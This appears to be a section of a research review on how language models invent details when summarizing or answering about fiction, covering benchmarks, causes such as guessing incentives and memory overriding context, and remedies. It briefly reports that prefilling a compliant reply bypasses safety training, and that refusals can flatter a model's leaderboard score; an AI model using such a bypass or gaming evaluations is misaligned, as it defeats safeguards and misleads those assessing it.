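*LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can detect errors in summaries of long fiction. Earlier collections of labeled story summaries, such as StorySumm and FABLES, relied on people to find the errors, which is slow, and neither tested the same task at several lengths. *LongNovel* draws on 29 Chinese novels and on English chapters from BookSum, an older collection. It has 6,354 examples, including 600 in the test set. The source texts are about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens long.

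It sorts errors into eight types. The examples below are made up to fit the bag story.

| Type | What the summary gets wrong | Example | Contradiction or invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | a character, organization or place | The bag was in a cellar | contradiction |
| Numerical | a quantity, age or sum of money | Neila found three vests | contradiction |
| Relation | how people are connected | Juanita is Neila's sister | either |
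| Logical inversion | whether something is so or not | Neila never opened the bag | contradiction |
| Event | what happened, how, or with what result | Neila threw the bag away | contradiction |
| Temporal | the order of events | Juanita came in before Neila opened the bag | contradiction |
| Causal | why something happened | Neila put the bag back because she heard Juanita | either |
| Event fabrication | an action, state or thought that the text doesn't support | Juanita tried on the vest | invention |

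Most of these types are contradictions. Only event fabrication consists mainly of invented details, while relation and causal errors can be either. A detector's overall score on *LongNovel* therefore mostly reflects how well it catches contradictions.

Some of the faulty summaries contain errors that models made on their own, and the rest contain planted errors. For the first group, GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o summarized the texts, two other models scored the summaries for consistency, and a third, Gemini 3 Flash, made the final judgment. For the second, models rewrote accurate summaries written by people to include one to three of the eight types of error. Half of the 600 test summaries are faulty, and 156 of those 300 contain planted errors.

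Two annotators checked 204 of the test summaries and reached an agreement of 0.902, which is very high for this kind of work. But they saw each faulty summary next to a sound one, so they could compare the two to see where to look. Finding an invented detail is much harder for someone with a single summary and a 100,000-token novel.

The detectors scored each summary's consistency with its source text. The table gives their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty summaries they caught and the share of sound ones they accepted. Random guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

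| Detector | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 60.8% | 53.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on *LongNovel* | 77.3% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5% | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

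The researchers conclude that performance falls as texts get longer. Most of the detectors did get worse, but the best one, DeepSeek-v4-flash, improved slightly. Each of the two longest lengths had only 100 summaries, so small differences in score mean little. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's 74% runs from 65% to 82%, which includes its score at every other length. Llama's score collapsed because it stopped following the instructions on longer inputs. It repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead, and the researchers counted those replies as wrong.

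GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the numerical errors but only 36% of the temporal ones, in which the summary puts the book's events in the wrong order. Detectors also raised false alarms when a summary described a series of actions or a conversation in general terms. They failed to connect the general description to the scenes behind it, which is also why models have trouble summarizing fiction.

Checking a summary piece by piece didn't reliably help. The researchers cut summaries into short segments, compared each segment with the matching part of the novel, and rejected the summary if any segment failed. At 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v3 fell from 68% to 51%, about the level of guessing, while GPT-5.2 rose slightly from 81% to 83%. A checker's mistakes add up across segments, just as a few bad sentences can spoil many summaries. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of sound segments will reject about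 40% of sound summaries that have ten segments.

The planted errors limit what the scores can show. A model told to insert a causal error may write one that is cruder or subtler than the causal errors models make by accident. *LongNovel* also can't be used to measure how often models invent details or which kinds of error they usually make, because half the test summaries are faulty by design and the eight error types are deliberately balanced.

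Planted errors also complicate the training results. Qwen3-8B scored 57.7% at 16,000 tokens after training on the models' own summaries alone, and 77.3% after training on the full set, which includes planted errors. The researchers take this as evidence that planting errors produces good training data. But the test set contains errors planted by the same process, so the model may have learned partly to recognize how the rewriting was done. Separate scores for planted and natural errors would show whether this explains the gain.

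### How often newer models add something

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, tested 28 models on 1,800 conversations, including 300 film and television screenplays. The screenplays averaged about 13,000 tokens and 19 speakers. DeepSeek-V3.2, which was not among the 28 models, split each summary into facts and checked them against the source. Of the leading models, GPT-5 did best on the screenplays, with 97.1% of its facts supported, compared with 96.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 96.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

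These scores are good, but summaries in this study contained about 22 facts on average. If GPT-5's errors on screenplays were independent and its summaries were of average length, about 48% of the summaries would contain at least one unsupported fact. The figure cannot be compared directly with FABLES, where the sources were about nine times longer and people checked the summaries.

Summaries of complete novels look far worse in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models 16 novels, most of them published in 2025, and asked for summaries that answered specific questions about the plot or themes. Between 45% and 64% of the sentences were faithful, depending on the model and the type of question. GPT-4o had the highest rate on questions about themes, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest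 on questions about the plot.

Much of the difference may come from the checking. The judge compared each sentence only with the 4,000-token section of the novel that the question was based on. If a model correctly mentioned something from another chapter, the judge would find no support for it. This would also help explain why sentences that matched none of the section's main facts did worst, with only 27% faithful for plot questions. The researchers had a good reason to use a single section, since GPT-4o matched experts' verdicts 91.6% of the time when given one section and only 52.9% when given the full text. But the method is safer for comparing models than for estimating how often they invent details.

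The models in both studies are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. There is still no study of current models like FABLES, in which people who had read the book checked every claim.

### Reasoning models, refusals and summary length

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs the best-known ranking of models by faithfulness, but the ranking uses no fiction. Vectara gives models articles on subjects such as law, medicine, sports and technology, and checks the summaries with its own classifier. The current version uses more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. A model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that the classifier classifies as unfaithful.

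When Vectara introduced this version, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Several models known for their reasoning did much worse. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. These results are only weak evidence that reasoning makes models invent more, because the models differ in many other ways and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite can also reason before it answers. Zhou and colleagues classify it as a reasoning model.

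Comparing versions of the same model is a better way to measure the effect of reasoning, which is small. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, 95.3% of the facts in Qwen3-235B's summaries were supported without reasoning and 93.9% with it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.7%, and the related DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first, scored 96.2%. The two versions of GLM-4.6 tied. However, reasoning models generally covered more of the important content. For example, DeepSeek-R1 included 72% of the key facts, compared with 60% for DeepSeek-V3.

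In other tests, reasoning models were more faithful. Deng and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained to reason had a share of faithful sentences about 13 points higher than a version without that training, although it recalled fewer of the key facts. Reasoning models also do well in a second ranking by Vectara's researchers. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge used for this ranking, FaithJudge, a language model that is given examples of hallucinations labeled by people before it gives a verdict. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates of 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15.9% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first. The tasks in this ranking include answering questions as well as summarizing. Still, the order of the models changes so much with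 the judge and the tasks that reasoning probably doesn't reliably make models much less faithful.

Vectara's prompt may be part of the reason, since it tells models to use only the passage and adds "Do not infer." A model that has reasoned about an article may be more inclined to state a conclusion that the article only implies, and a strict classifier could reject it. The rule is reasonable for news summaries, but under it a summary of the story about the summit would have to leave out the narrator's death, which the story only implies.

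Refusals can make a model look better than it is. Vectara's prompt lets a model reply that it can't summarize a text, and the hallucination rate excludes those articles. In August 2025, on an earlier and easier version of the test, Kimi K2 had a rate of 1.1%, close to the leaders, but it had summarized only 89.5% of the articles. If it had summarized the rest and made an error in every summary, its rate would have been about 11.5%. That is the worst case, but the articles a model declines are unlikely to be easy. Vectara publishes the answer rate for this reason, and its list of the 25 best models included only those that answered for at least 95% of the articles.

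Longer summaries have the reverse effect, because a single unsupported sentence makes the classifier reject the whole text. If 1% of a model's sentences are unsupported and errors are independent, about 10% of its ten-sentence summaries and 18% of its twenty-sentence summaries will contain an error. A model can therefore drop in the ranking just by writing more. Subbiah and colleagues found no link between summary length and quality, but they asked every model for about 400 words. They also had writers rate each summary on a four-point scale, so one extra error would not necessarily lower the score.

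Summary length may also help explain why Vectara found higher rates for longer articles. Its prompt allows a summary to be up to a fifth as long as the original, so a longer article leaves room for more sentences and more errors. Zhou and colleagues counted individual facts, which removes this effect, and found no simple decline with length. GPT-5's facts were supported 98.2% of the time for meetings, which averaged about 10,000 tokens, and 93.1% of the time for everyday conversations, which averaged about 215. Everyday conversations were the shortest category but the least faithful for most of the models. People who know each other leave a lot unsaid, and a model summarizing their chat has to guess some of it, as it does with dialogue in a novel.

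## Why models add details the passage lacks

Models sometimes invent details even when the text has no gap to fill. Nothing in the backpack story called for a guess, yet a model said there was a note in the backpack. Researchers have offered four kinds of explanation for such details: expectations learned from training text, scoring that rewards guesses, faults in how models carry information from the passage to the answer, and a tendency towards storytelling. More than one may contribute to the same answer.

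### Expectations from training text

After the words "In the bag, there was a", nouns such as "note" or "book" are likely in ordinary English, while "vest" is unlikely. The story about Neila's bag raises the probability of "vest", so the story and the model's learned expectations push its prediction toward different words.

Suppose, for example, that without the story a model would give "note" a probability of 10%, "vest" 0.1%, and every other word no more than 10%. Suppose that adding the story multiplies the weight of "vest" by some factor and leaves the other weights unchanged, and that the model then rescales all the weights to add up to 100%.

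| Factor for "vest" | "vest" | "note" | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no story) | 0.1% | 10% | 89.9% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 81.8% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 5.0% | 45.0% |
| 10,000 | 90.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% |

At a factor of 100, the two words are equally likely. With a smaller factor, "note" remains the more likely word, even though the story has made "vest" many times more likely than before. Real models don't combine the two influences this simply, but the example shows that a model can use the story and still name something else.

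The story mentions no second object, so once the model has written "a vest and a", its next word depends almost entirely on learned expectations. The model made the error earlier, when it wrote "and" instead of ending the sentence.

An invented word also affects what the model writes next. Once "note" is in the answer, the model is likely to continue with "that said", then a quotation mark, then the sort of message a note might contain. Each step is reasonable in a text that contains a note, so whatever explains the word "note" may be enough to explain the message in the backpack.

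Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found a pattern that fits this account. They used responses that four open models had written from supplied documents. People had marked the unsupported stretches, which were typically six to eight tokens long. For each token, Snel and Oh calculated the entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many words. Entropy separated the first token of an unsupported stretch from supported tokens fairly well, scoring nearly 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For later tokens, the score was only slightly above 0.5, because by then the model was about as certain as when it reported something from the document.

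Part of this difference may be unrelated to invention, because the first word of any new phrase is usually harder to predict than the rest. The researchers compared unsupported stretches with supported text from the same positions in a sequence, but not with the openings of supported phrases, so their comparison doesn't rule out this explanation.

Experiments that change the first words give more direct evidence of commitment. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reviews several. In one, writing the first few tokens of a compliant reply for a model was enough to get past its safety training. Models that describe pictures show a related effect. In *First Logit Boosting* (2026), nouns after "A" named objects missing from the picture more often than nouns after "The", which makes sense because "a" usually introduces something new. *NoLan* (2026) reports that a picture's influence on the next word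 tends to shrink as the description gets longer, although not steadily. A story's influence may fade differently because the model receives it as text.

If invented details come from learned expectations, models with similar training should invent similar details. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested this with 13 models in *Shared Imagination*. One model wrote a multiple-choice question about a concept that doesn't exist and marked one of the four options as correct, then another model answered it. The answers matched the marked option 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When the first model wrote a paragraph about the concept before writing the question, the figure rose to 86%, even though the second model wasn't shown the paragraph.

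Some of this agreement came from clues in the options. In the questions based on paragraphs, the correct option was often the longest. But choosing the longest option would not have produced 86%, and the researchers did much worse than the models when they guessed the answers themselves. The models also showed similar agreement on questions about imaginary short stories. These models are from 2024 or earlier, but the result suggests that invented details follow shared patterns.

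Learned expectations explain why a model is more likely to invent a note than a trombone. They don't explain why models with broadly similar training data differ so much in how often they invent details, or why a model so rarely answers "The story doesn't say", even though that is also an ordinary English sentence.

### The reward for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models fail to abstain partly because of pretraining and partly because of how developers score them afterwards.

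The first part compares writing an answer with judging one. Imagine a collection of responses, half of them valid and half of them plausible errors chosen at random. A language model can serve as a judge by classifying a response as valid if it gives that response a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes responses is tied to its error rate as a judge:

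error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

V is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and E is the smallest number of plausible wrong ones. δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often things occur in the training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. If a model misclassifies 5% of the collection, and V/E and δ are negligible, at least 10% of its own responses will be errors.

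"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned it can't work it out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every date in the training data is right.

The theorem covers prompts, including those made up of a story and a question. But the birthday argument doesn't apply to them, because it depends on the model lacking information. A model that has the bag story in its prompt has everything it needs to judge that "a vest" is correct. The theorem implies that a model that misjudges answers about stories will also write wrong ones, but it doesn't explain why a model would misjudge an answer that the story states.

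The second part concerns how tests are scored. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has any chance of being right, the model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that one gave partial credit for expressing uncertainty and the rest gave none.

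They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the model's probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. For example, a threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 60% sure of its answer can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 90%, it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3, or 0.6 points, so it should answer. Under ordinary scoring, the model should answer in both cases.

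In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more often when the prompt stated a higher confidence threshold. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points for wrong answers, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained every time.

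These results show that the models guess too much, but not that scoring caused it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. It argues that developers choose data, methods and models that raise test scores, and that these choices favor guessing. In AbstentionBench's matched pairs, models abstained less after reasoning training, which fits this claim, but training two copies of one model under different scoring rules would test it better.

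The argument applies only partly to reading, because the incentive to invent details depends on which questions the developers include in a test. A reading test can include unanswerable questions and count abstention as correct. Suppose a model is asked what color the vest was, and it assigns a 70% chance that the story doesn't say and a 10% chance that the expected answer is "blue". On such a test, abstaining earns 0.7 points on average and "blue" earns 0.1, so ordinary scoring favors admitting that the story doesn't say. On a test that expects a specific answer to every question, as most false-belief tests do, abstaining earns nothing and "blue" still earns 0.1.

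The argument from lenient scoring is even weaker when a model adds details to a correct answer. If the correct answer is "a vest" and a lenient grader accepts "a vest and a note", adding the note doesn't change the score. Lenient scoring can therefore explain why training didn't remove such additions, but not why a model produces them.

### How stored knowledge overrides the passage

Most language models process text in layers, each with two main parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to the current one, so they can carry "vest" from the story to the answer. Feed-forward networks then transform the information at each position, and they store much of the model's knowledge about the world. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes one way each part can cause reading to fail. The attention heads may not retain information from the passage, or the feed-forward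 networks may overwrite it with stored knowledge.

Researchers usually study this with passages that contradict a well-known fact. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question asking for the capital of Poland. The models gave the true capital 30% of the time on average. Larger models relied on memory more, partly because they had memorized more facts. Some small models never corrected a false claim about who wrote a book, but they also couldn't name the author when the prompt left out the claim.

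Small changes to the prompt also affected whether models answered from the passage or from memory. Replacing the question with a sentence to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of", changed one 14-billion-parameter model's rate of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. Placing an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised one model's use of the claim from 29% to 93%, but lowered other models' use of it by as much as 39 points. Only a coherent passage elaborating the claim made every model more likely to follow it. A story is a coherent passage, so models should be more likely to follow it too.

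Fouilhé and colleagues also looked at where in the network the choice appears. They converted the activations after each layer into word probabilities and compared the probabilities of the two capitals. In every family of models, one capital became clearly more probable than the other only in the second half of the layers.

Other researchers have changed the outcome by intervening inside the model. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) confirmed that strengthening or weakening certain attention heads shifts answers between the prompt's claim and the stored fact. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes work that found a single direction in one layer's activations that can be used to increase or decrease reliance on the prompt. The attention heads are less dependable than the 2025 result suggests, because research that Fouilhé and colleagues review found that heads favoring the prompt and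 heads favoring memory can swap roles when the conflict between the two sources changes slightly.

Newer models still have the problem. In *Task Matters* (2025), GPT-5.2's score on one group of knowledge-intensive tasks fell by about 31 points when the supplied text conflicted with what the model had learned.

This research explains contradictions better than it explains invented details. Stored knowledge could account for a glass slipper in the altered *Cinderella*, but not for a note in Neila's bag. A model that failed to carry "vest" forward could name another object in its place, but the answer "a vest and a note" includes the vest. The experiments all give the model two candidate answers, one from the prompt and one from memory, and the note comes from neither.

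If a model's internal state differs when it is about to invent a detail, a program could use that difference to stop it in time. Snel and Oh measured one such signal, entropy, but it is too noisy to use alone. With a score of 0.8, a detector might catch 70% of the first tokens of unsupported stretches while wrongly flagging 25% of supported tokens. In a 100-token answer with one invented detail, it would raise about 25 false alarms. The probes that detected unsolvable mathematics problems did better, but those results may not extend to stories.

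Internal signals can also affect what a model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with the option to abstain. It concludes that confidence influences abstention beyond what question difficulty explains. This can both help and hinder the detection of invented details, since a model can be confident in a detail that the passage lacks.

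### The narrative hypothesis

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) suggest that hallucination is a by-product of storytelling. People sometimes fill gaps in their memory with a plausible story and believe it, which psychiatrists call confabulation. Sui and colleagues argue that language models similarly tend to turn incomplete information into a coherent narrative, and that this tendency can be useful.

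If models add details because they tend to tell stories, hallucinated text should be more like a story than accurate text. To test this, researchers trained a classifier on Reddit posts to estimate the probability that a text tells a story, then applied it to replies from three collections of conversations.

| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Story score, hallucinated | Story score, accurate |
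|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | people | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | people and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The hallucinated replies scored higher in all three datasets, but the differences are weak evidence about language models. People wrote the hallucinated replies in FaithDial, which has the largest difference. A model wrote all of those in HaluEval, where the difference is 0.017, about a ninth of the typical spread among replies. FaithDial's accurate group also includes replies that annotators labeled "generic" or "uncooperative". A reply that says very little can hardly tell a story, so these replies may account for some of FaithDial's difference.

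Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested whether storytelling causes hallucination or is only correlated with it by removing the parts of a model that respond to stories. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into thousands of simpler patterns called features. In two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found the features whose activity rose most consistently with how story-like a text was (2,529 in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama). They subtracted these features while the models ran, and for comparison subtracted the same number of randomly chosen features.

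The removal did affect storytelling. Three of the researchers compared 90 pairs of Llama's stories without knowing which was which, and in 78 they judged the version with random features removed more story-like. Sometimes Llama didn't tell a story and instead wrote, for instance, "I don't know what to write about a disappearance."

The next table shows how removing the story features changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with removing random ones. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. In the last three tests, the model had to give a higher probability to an accurate or supported response than to a false or unsupported one.

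| Test | Gives the model a text to rely on | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the ending of a short English story | yes | −9.1 ± 2.3 | −6.4 ± 1.9 |
| TruthfulQA | no | +2.8 ± 2.2 | +2.5 ± 2.2 |
| FaithDial | yes | −2.0 ± 1.2 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| BEGIN | yes | +0.5 ± 1.6 | +0.5 ± 1.4 |

If storytelling causes hallucination, all the numbers in the last three rows should be positive. Only the TruthfulQA result is clearly positive, and that benchmark tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, without giving them a passage. On FaithDial, where the model has a text to be faithful to, Gemma got worse. On BEGIN, the effect could be anywhere from zero to a gain of about two points.

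These results leave the hypothesis with little support as an account of reading. They don't refute it, because the models chose between prewritten responses. A model could rank such responses well and still add a note when writing its own, and Liu and colleagues say that models still need to be tested on free writing. The features also match storytelling only roughly, since the automatic descriptions of many mention only punctuation or grammar.

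The storytelling hypothesis is also harder to apply when the passage is itself a story. In a conversation about facts, an answer that turns into a story stands out. But an accurate answer about Neila's bag is already part of a story, so the model can add a note without becoming more narrative. The hypothesis fits the note in the backpack best if the model was responding to a completion prompt, but that prompt would itself have invited a story.

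### Remedies as tests of the causes

If models invent details because the prompt seems to demand an answer, explicit permission to abstain should help. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models, using factual questions without passages. The models abstained only 20% of the time on average, even though the prompt offered 75% of the credit for a correct answer if they abstained. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this rate to 91%.

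When the models had to answer, they got between 35% and 61% of the questions right. With the added line, they answered only 9% of the questions, so they must have declined many that they would have answered correctly, amounting to roughly a quarter or more of all the questions.

The stakes also had almost no effect on whether the models answered. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they scored 0.04. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found similar behavior in models told outright to use their confidence to avoid penalties. They kept answering, and their scores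 fell below zero as the penalties grew.

The wording of the prompt can change how often a model declines to answer without making it weigh the risk of error. This is evidence against picturing a model as a test-taker who calculates whether to guess, though it is compatible with the claim that scoring shapes models during training. For stories, adding a line such as "If the story doesn't say, reply 'not stated'" to the prompt would probably reduce invented answers but cause some needless refusals.

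Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, so asking a model to quote the relevant sentence before it answers can help. If the answer follows "She found a vest", the model is more likely to choose "vest" over "note". The content of the quotation should matter, since *On the Tip of the Tongue* found that a generic opening with no information about the answer didn't improve factual answers. Quoting should therefore prevent the answer "a note" more often than "a vest and a note", because no sentence in the story specifies that she found only the vest. It could also hurt on questions that depend on the whole story. In FABLES, models were worse at checking summaries of novels when given selected quotations than when given the complete book.

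Another approach changes how the program chooses words. It runs the model twice at each step, once with the passage and once without, and favors words that the passage made more likely. One version uses this rule:

new weight = (probability with passage)² ÷ (probability without passage)

In the made-up example at the start of this section, a factor of 100 left "vest" and "note" tied at 9.1%. The rule squares the factor to 10,000, which gives "vest" 90.9% and "note" 0.9%. After "a vest and a", however, the story doesn't make any object more likely than another, so the rule leaves "note" about as likely as before. If learned expectations cause inventions as they do in the example, this remedy should reduce substitutions much more than additions. It also roughly doubles the computation and can suppress ordinary knowledge that an answer needs. *NoLan* applies the same general idea to pictures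 by weakening words that the model would have produced without the image.

A program can also request two answers and abstain if they disagree, as Kalai and colleagues tried in their 2026 study. The table gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers without and with this check. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct, without → with | Wrong, without → with |
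|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed a third of Claude's wrong answers and about two thirds of the others', but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points. Every model would therefore have scored lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, which is the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. The check works when a model guesses differently each time, as it may with an obscure date. It would catch fewer invented details that learned expectations make likely, because the model may repeat the same detail.

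Rewarding abstention during training is the most direct test of the incentive argument. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes this. In a related test of prompts, it set penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above about 99% confidence. Moon cites a study in which models trained to abstain ended up abstaining from everything.

Teaching one model to follow whatever threshold the user states has proved harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier attempts that failed. One group attributed its failure to noise from training on many thresholds at once, and the other to the model's limited capacity. Moon tried it with a model with 7 billion weights. When the model was trained on two thresholds, it didn't follow new ones consistently. When it was trained on four, it answered fewer questions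 as the threshold rose but still often departed from the rule it had learned. The two-threshold model also stopped abstaining when Moon added a single line to the prompt.

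## What it means for an answer to be grounded in a story

The remedies for invented details are all meant to produce answers based on the story, a property researchers call grounding. The term "grounding" has at least four senses, and a model can pass a test for one while failing a test for another.

| Sense | What it requires | A test on the bag story |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The passage backs the answer | Find the sentences that make "a vest" true |
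| Dependence | The answer would change if the passage changed | Replace the vest with a scarf and ask again |
| Tracking | The model keeps an updated record of who and what is where | Ask where everything is after each sentence |
| Reference | Words connect to things through perception or action | Show the model a vest and a plate, and ask which is the vest |

A reader can check whether the story supports an answer by comparing the two, without knowing how the model produced the answer. The other senses of "grounded" concern the model itself, so checking them requires an experiment.

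### A score for dependence

A simple score measures how much a story affects an answer:

score = log p(answer | story, question) − log p(answer | question)

The vertical bar means "given", and the logarithm is the natural one. Suppose a model gives "vest" a probability of 0.001 when it has only the question and 0.9 when it also has the story. The score is the logarithm of 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or of 900, which is about 6.8. If "note" has a probability of 0.02 both times, its score is 0, because the story made no difference to it. (These numbers, and the others in this part of the section, are made up.)

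*Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) traces this comparison to 2022 work on hallucinated summaries. The remedy that favors words the passage made more likely uses the same comparison. It multiplies a word's probability by the ratio of its probability with the passage to its probability without it. The score is the logarithm of this ratio.

The score measures a change in probability, so an answer that rises from 0.000001 to 0.0009 also scores 6.8, although the model would almost never give it. A long answer can also score high when part of it is invented. The probability of an answer is a product over its words, so its score is a sum, and "a vest and a note" can total 6.8 with 6.8 for the vest and 0 for the invented note. To find the invented part, a tester has to score each object separately.

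Removing the story can also distort the comparison. Asked only "What was in the bag?", a good model will reply that the question doesn't specify which bag. If this lowers the probability of "note" to 0.0001, then a probability of 0.02 with the story gives a score of 5.3, even if any story about a bag would have raised the probability as much. *Two Views, Two Strengths* describes a 2024 method that avoids this problem by replacing the real passage with a random one, so that the evidence changes but the form of the prompt doesn't.

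### Support without dependence, and dependence without support

Ma and colleagues' template gives every container a label. Because a label is a piece of writing, mentioning one may raise the probability a model assigns to other written things, such as notes. A note in the model's answer would then depend on the story, even though nothing in the story supports it.

Conversely, a model can use memory to give an answer that the story supports but barely affects. In the Sherlock Holmes story "A Case of Identity", a young woman's fiancé vanishes, and he turns out to have been her stepfather, James Windibank, in disguise. A model that has memorized the plot can name Windibank without reading the story.

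| Answer | Probability without the story | Probability with the story | Score | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vest" | 0.001 | 0.9 | 6.8 | yes |
| "Note", if the label has no effect | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | no |
| "Note", if the label makes writing more likely | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.1 | no |
| "James Windibank", from memory | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | yes |

The real note in the backpack was probably only partly grounded in the story. It named the owner as Norina, an unusual name that a model would be very unlikely to produce without reading the story. So the message probably depended on the passage, even if the word "note" did not.

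An invented note therefore counts against support by definition, but it counts against dependence only if an experiment shows that the story did not affect the note.

A score near 0 doesn't prove that a model ignores the passage, either. A model given the Holmes story might use the text and reach the same answer it had memorized in training. To tell whether the answer came from the text or from memory, someone has to change the culprit in the story and see whether the answer changes too.

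### Asking the question with the passage removed

*Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports a test of this kind that uses images instead of stories. OpenAI took questions about charts in scientific papers from the CharXiv collection and deleted the charts. Its o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The questions presupposed a chart, much as "What did the note say?" presupposes a note, so the test measures whether a model points out that the source is missing as well as whether it makes things up. Both models are now more than a year old.

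A model can answer correctly without the source by remembering the answer or by using patterns in the test. The Decoder reports on a study in which models kept up to 99% of their accuracy on medical image tests when they had no images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it beat both the leading models and radiologists on that test, presumably because it had learned patterns in the questions and answers. A test about stories could have the same weakness if, for example, the right answer was usually the last container listed.

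Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, removed the passages from reading tests based largely on Wikipedia. On one test, HotpotQA, GPT-4o still gave exactly the expected answer to 41% of the questions, compared with 69% when it had the passages. The researchers call this leakage and suggest that models had memorized parts of the tests. But a model could also answer many such questions from ordinary knowledge, such as the name of a capital, which wouldn't be enough to answer a question about Neila's bag.

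They also kept the passages and rewrote the questions so that the old answers should no longer fit. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the old answer to 40% of the HotpotQA questions and GPT-4o to 18%, although the models could reply "I don't know". This is more direct evidence against dependence, because the passage was available and the question had changed. However, GPT-4o wrote the new questions, and some may have accidentally kept the same correct answer.

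For fiction, the best evidence comes from *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a model to write 11,584 questions about 103 novels, with help from the novels' encyclopedia pages. They then had four leading models of 2025 try to answer without the books, and dropped every question that any of them got right. This memory test and other checks left 1,124 questions. The memory test accounted for most of the removals, so a correct answer to a typical question about a well-known novel may be weak evidence that a model has read the copy in its prompt.

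On the questions left after filtering, no model scored above 11.7% without the books. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6% with the full text, so most of its correct answers must have depended on the novels. But the filter is strict enough to remove a question if any one model already knew the answer, even when other models would have answered it by reading.

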